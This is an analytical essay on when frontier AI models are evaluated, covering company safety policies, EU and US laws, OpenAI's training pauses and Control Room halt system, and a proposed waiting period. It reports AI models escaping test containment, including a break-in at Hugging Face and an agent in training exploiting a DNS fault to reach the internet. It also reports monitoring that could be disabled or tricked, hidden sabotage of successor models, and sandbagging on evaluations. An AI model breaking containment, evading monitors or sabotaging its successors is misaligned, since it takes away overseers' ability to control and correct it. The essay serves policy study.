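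The model mainly responsible for the break-in was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a rule requiring tests before release would not have applied to it. The break-in happened during a safety evaluation, so early testing is safe only if the test environment can contain the model.

Early tests may also miss things the finished model can do, and repeated testing uses time and computing power. A developer could rely more on monitoring the models it uses internally, but monitoring can fail too. By May 2026, METR had placed a researcher inside Anthropic for three weeks to work out how a hostile version of Claude could run without permission, according to an interview by Wiblin. The advocacy newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* (2026) reports that the researcher found fairly simple ways to disable or trick the monitoring system. AI agents were not yet reliable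 enough to carry out these attacks themselves, but the researcher warned that better models might be.

### What the leading companies require

In its first safety policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The policy also required a full set of tests at least every three months, or whenever "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute measures the computing used in training and also counts improvements in method.

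The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no compute trigger and only a conditional promise to delay. Anthropic explains that if it paused alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace. It now promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could automate AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
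- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain catastrophic risk. It then delays until its own safeguards are as good.

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. It may still pause at other times, but the policy doesn't require it to.

The policy relies mainly on a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a model in internal use, it has 30 days to publish after determining that the model poses significantly more risk than earlier ones. A model could therefore help with Anthropic's research for weeks before outsiders learn of the risk. Outside reviewers can't stop that use, because the policy requires their review only in some cases and they are asked to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. The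 chief executive may already have approved the company's plans by then.

Harm from internal use can be very hard to undo. For example, a model that helps train its successor could hide a flaw in it. Under Anthropic's policy, irreversible sabotage generally means sabotage that nobody notices. This is sensible because engineers can't roll back a change they don't know about.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, "High" and "Critical." OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The company's leaders can reject the recommendations of an internal safety group, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’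 Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs to pass a safety review before entering the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment, because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Before staff use the model for ordinary work, where it can access the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, OpenAI tests it for signs that it evades restrictions and for how easily people can monitor it. One test replays records of staff using OpenAI's programming tool.

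Google updated its framework in September 2026 to track levels below its red lines, which gives it a warning before a model reaches a red line (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). Later that month, it withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public because of safety concerns, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers outside testing and whether the model recognized tests or deliberately did badly on them.

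The table compares the three companies' requirements. Google DeepMind's entries are from the September 2025 version of its framework, except where another date appears.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | No compute trigger; conditional promises to delay | Safeguards if a model reaches Critical | Early-warning tests, meant to flag a danger before the next round |
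| Before internal deployment | No test required in advance; analysis within 30 days of finding a significantly riskier model | Safety review and tests | Safety review for large-scale use of models with advanced AI research abilities |
| Before outside access | Published analysis if the model is significantly more capable | Safety review; adequate safeguards if it reaches High | Safety review if it reaches a critical level; tracked levels added in 2026 |
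| Before publishing weights | Does not publish its models' weights | No separate threshold; worst-case tests for gpt-oss in 2025 | Misuse tests for its open model Gemma 3 in 2025 |
| After major changes | New analysis if the released model is significantly more capable | New assessment after an unexpectedly large gain in capability | Updated safety case if monitoring shows a need |
| At fixed intervals | Risk Report every 3–6 months | Reassessment about every six months under EU rules | No set interval |

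A model's capabilities trigger most of these requirements, while elapsed time matters mainly for the regular reports. OpenAI's rules come closest to requiring evaluation before the step that is hardest to undo, because a model must pass a review before it reaches the company's own systems. At all three companies, however, executives who want to release the model also decide whether the evidence is good enough. DeepSeek, which is not in the table, requires separate approval to publish a model's weights.

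### OpenAI's pauses and halt system

A company can stop its own work when the evidence is alarming. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its newest model for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking.

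On September 20, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot by exploiting a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job about two and a half hours later. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

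In November, OpenAI described Control Room, a new system for stopping research jobs. A monitoring model checks other models' activity and can raise an alarm or pause a job. Control Room then marks the job as stopped, and the software that runs the model rejects the job's next request. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay, which occurs because the software stores permissions for a short time. If Control Room fails, the models it covers stop too. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that Control Room covers all research jobs using OpenAI's most advanced models, while public services have separate ways to shut down.

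A 35-second halt would have made little difference in September if OpenAI spent most of the two and a half hours deciding what to do. OpenAI has since made the more useful change of stopping a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. But detection that takes 15 minutes comes too late to recall a message the model has already sent. Containment therefore has to work before the job starts, and OpenAI now regularly tests it by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

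These pauses are good evidence that a safety problem can interrupt development at a leading company. But OpenAI chose when to stop and when to resume, and outsiders had no power to extend the pauses.

### Public rules in Europe and the United States

The EU AI Act, which is binding, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will, so the Commission can learn of the model before training ends. The developer must also evaluate the model and reduce the risks. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, August 2026).

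The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. If they are right, the Act's strongest powers apply only after some of the most dangerous work is done. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from tests, which may soon settle the question.

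The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to run lighter tests at chosen points during development and a full risk assessment before release. They also agree not to go ahead if they judge the risk unacceptable, and to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which matches the company's safety practices to this code and to California's law. The legal framework uses compute thresholds, but OpenAI says its own Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

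California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and is also binding. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its stricter duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, and they must publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new or substantially modified model.

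SB 53 covers internal use too. A large developer has to explain how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company, and normally sends the state a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months. The state can't block a model because of a bad result, but it can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks the rules, including its own framework.

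The US federal system is harder to classify. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that the government used export controls to force the withdrawal of Anthropic's models the same month. The government also got OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6's first release. A bad evaluation result could therefore stop a release in practice. But The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework, so companies and the public can't easily tell which results would stop a release.

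Three major proposals were pending in Congress in early December. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Rule | Binding? | When evaluation comes | Can a bad result stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Before release and in use; research exemption disputed | Yes, the Commission can restrict sales in the EU |
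| EU Code of Practice | No, but signatories can use it to show compliance | During development, before release, after major changes and about every six months | The company decides, under the Commission's supervision |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | By release; summaries on internal use about every three months | No |
| US voluntary framework | No | Up to 30 days before release | Not formally, but export controls can |
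| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Not law | Set by a new regulator; no binding federal safety standards | Yes, if passed |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Not law | Before release, with approval required | Yes, if passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Not law; discussion draft | During development, by evaluators inside companies | Yes, if passed |

No rule in force requires independent approval before a developer starts using a model internally or publishes its weights. The MONITOR Act would be the most useful for open weights if its approval requirement covered them, because a regulator could then act before the first download. For internal use, the SAFE AI Act looks stronger, since evaluators inside a company could see a model before release. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and several generations of models could appear in that time.

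In May 2026, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* described nearly every AI bill in Congress as focused on tests before public release. The SAFE AI Act shows that some lawmakers have since considered earlier stages. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, the Act's prospects may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses.

### Amodei's proposed waiting period

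In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model internally to help build the next one. This would give people time to examine each model before it can influence its successor. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses his other principles, including required risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators with employee-like access. Amodei would also let the government block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

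*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait of its own and delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Two weeks is enough for many automated tests, but METR's exercise inside Anthropic took three weeks. A similar study of each new model would fit within the proposed legal wait but not within Anthropic's current one.

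The proposed wait is well timed because it comes before a step whose effects could be hard to notice and undo. But if the wait simply expires, the developer can go ahead despite a bad evaluation result. To prevent that, the law would need to let a regulator extend the wait or block training, a power Amodei also proposes.

Lawmakers would also have to define "much stronger". Suppose the wait applied only when a model scored at least 10 points higher than the previous one. A developer could release three models, each 6 points better than the last, and gain 18 points without waiting. Comparing each model with the last one that went through a full wait would prevent this.

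Some critics want much more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. The objection is fair if nobody yet knows how to make much stronger systems safe. During a 60-day wait, researchers can find that a particular model is dangerous, but they are unlikely to solve the general problem.

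### Shortened testing periods

A required evaluation can still be too short to find dangerous abilities. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some recent models. Testers had six months to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

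These accounts came largely from unnamed people. A test that took weeks in 2023 might now take an afternoon, though automation helps most when evaluators already know what to test for. If the tester's account of GPT-4 is right, a 14-day wait would have missed those abilities, a 60-day wait would have ended around when they were discovered, and a 90-day wait would have left about a month to act. OpenAI's more recent practice looks better than the 2025 report suggests, since outside testers began attacking GPT-5.6 about three weeks before its limited preview and five weeks before its general release.

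Frequent deadlines can shorten tests too. Anthropic found that its old three-month interval led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2024) reported finishing one round three days late because the extra time gave better results. Some of its tests had also left out basic ways to draw out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

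Longer intervals between evaluations allow better tests but give a model more time to change. A regulator could require quick automated checks after every major change and a slower study twice a year. It could also set a minimum testing time based on how long evaluators took to find serious problems in past models. If they needed six weeks to find most of them, a two-week test before publishing weights would be too short.

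### Can early rules become locked in?

Rules can be as hard to change as technologies. Companies hire staff and build systems to comply with a law, and some may come to prefer it because it burdens their rivals. If lawmakers choose the wrong threshold or time for testing, the mistake could last for years.

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, which shows how quickly ideas about evaluation change. If Congress had copied the first version into law, developers might still have to meet the three-month deadline that Anthropic found harmful. Many bills also tied evaluation to public release, and such a law would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. However, Anthropic also used its freedom to revise the policy to weaken its promise to pause. Regulators need room to correct their rules, but a company is not really bound by a rule it can rewrite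 just before the rule applies.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and build the capacity to regulate well later. The experts and institutions this requires take a long time to develop, so waiting until the risks are obvious could leave too little time. Winter and Bullock recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protections, better security for model weights and the capacity to test models before deployment. They also want definitions that regulators can update more easily than a statute.

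This is a good answer to much of the lock-in objection. A government that trains 50 evaluators can have them test something else next year, whereas a law that bans a particular design may be difficult to repeal. The EU has already built in some flexibility by letting the Commission change the compute threshold without a new Act.

Winter and Bullock probably understate the costs. They expect their proposals to place a negligible burden on companies, but one option is mandatory testing, and a required test that delays a release by two months could cost a company a lot. They also argue that almost anything that slightly improves the odds of a good transition to very powerful AI would be worth its cost. That argument is little help to a government choosing between a testing center and better security for model weights.

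Evaluators also need the authority to act on their findings, not just the capacity to test. The committee that studied leaded gasoline in the 1920s could ask for more research but couldn't stop sales in the meantime. Without this authority, an AI testing center could discover that a model is dangerous and be unable to stop its developer from publishing the weights the next day.

A law could limit both risks by defining the power to delay releases and leaving the technical tests to a regulator. For example, it could let the regulator delay publication of a model's weights for up to 90 days, and for longer only if the regulator published its evidence and a court agreed. The regulator could revise its tests every year. Congress could let the power to delay expire after five years if it turned out to be a mistake.
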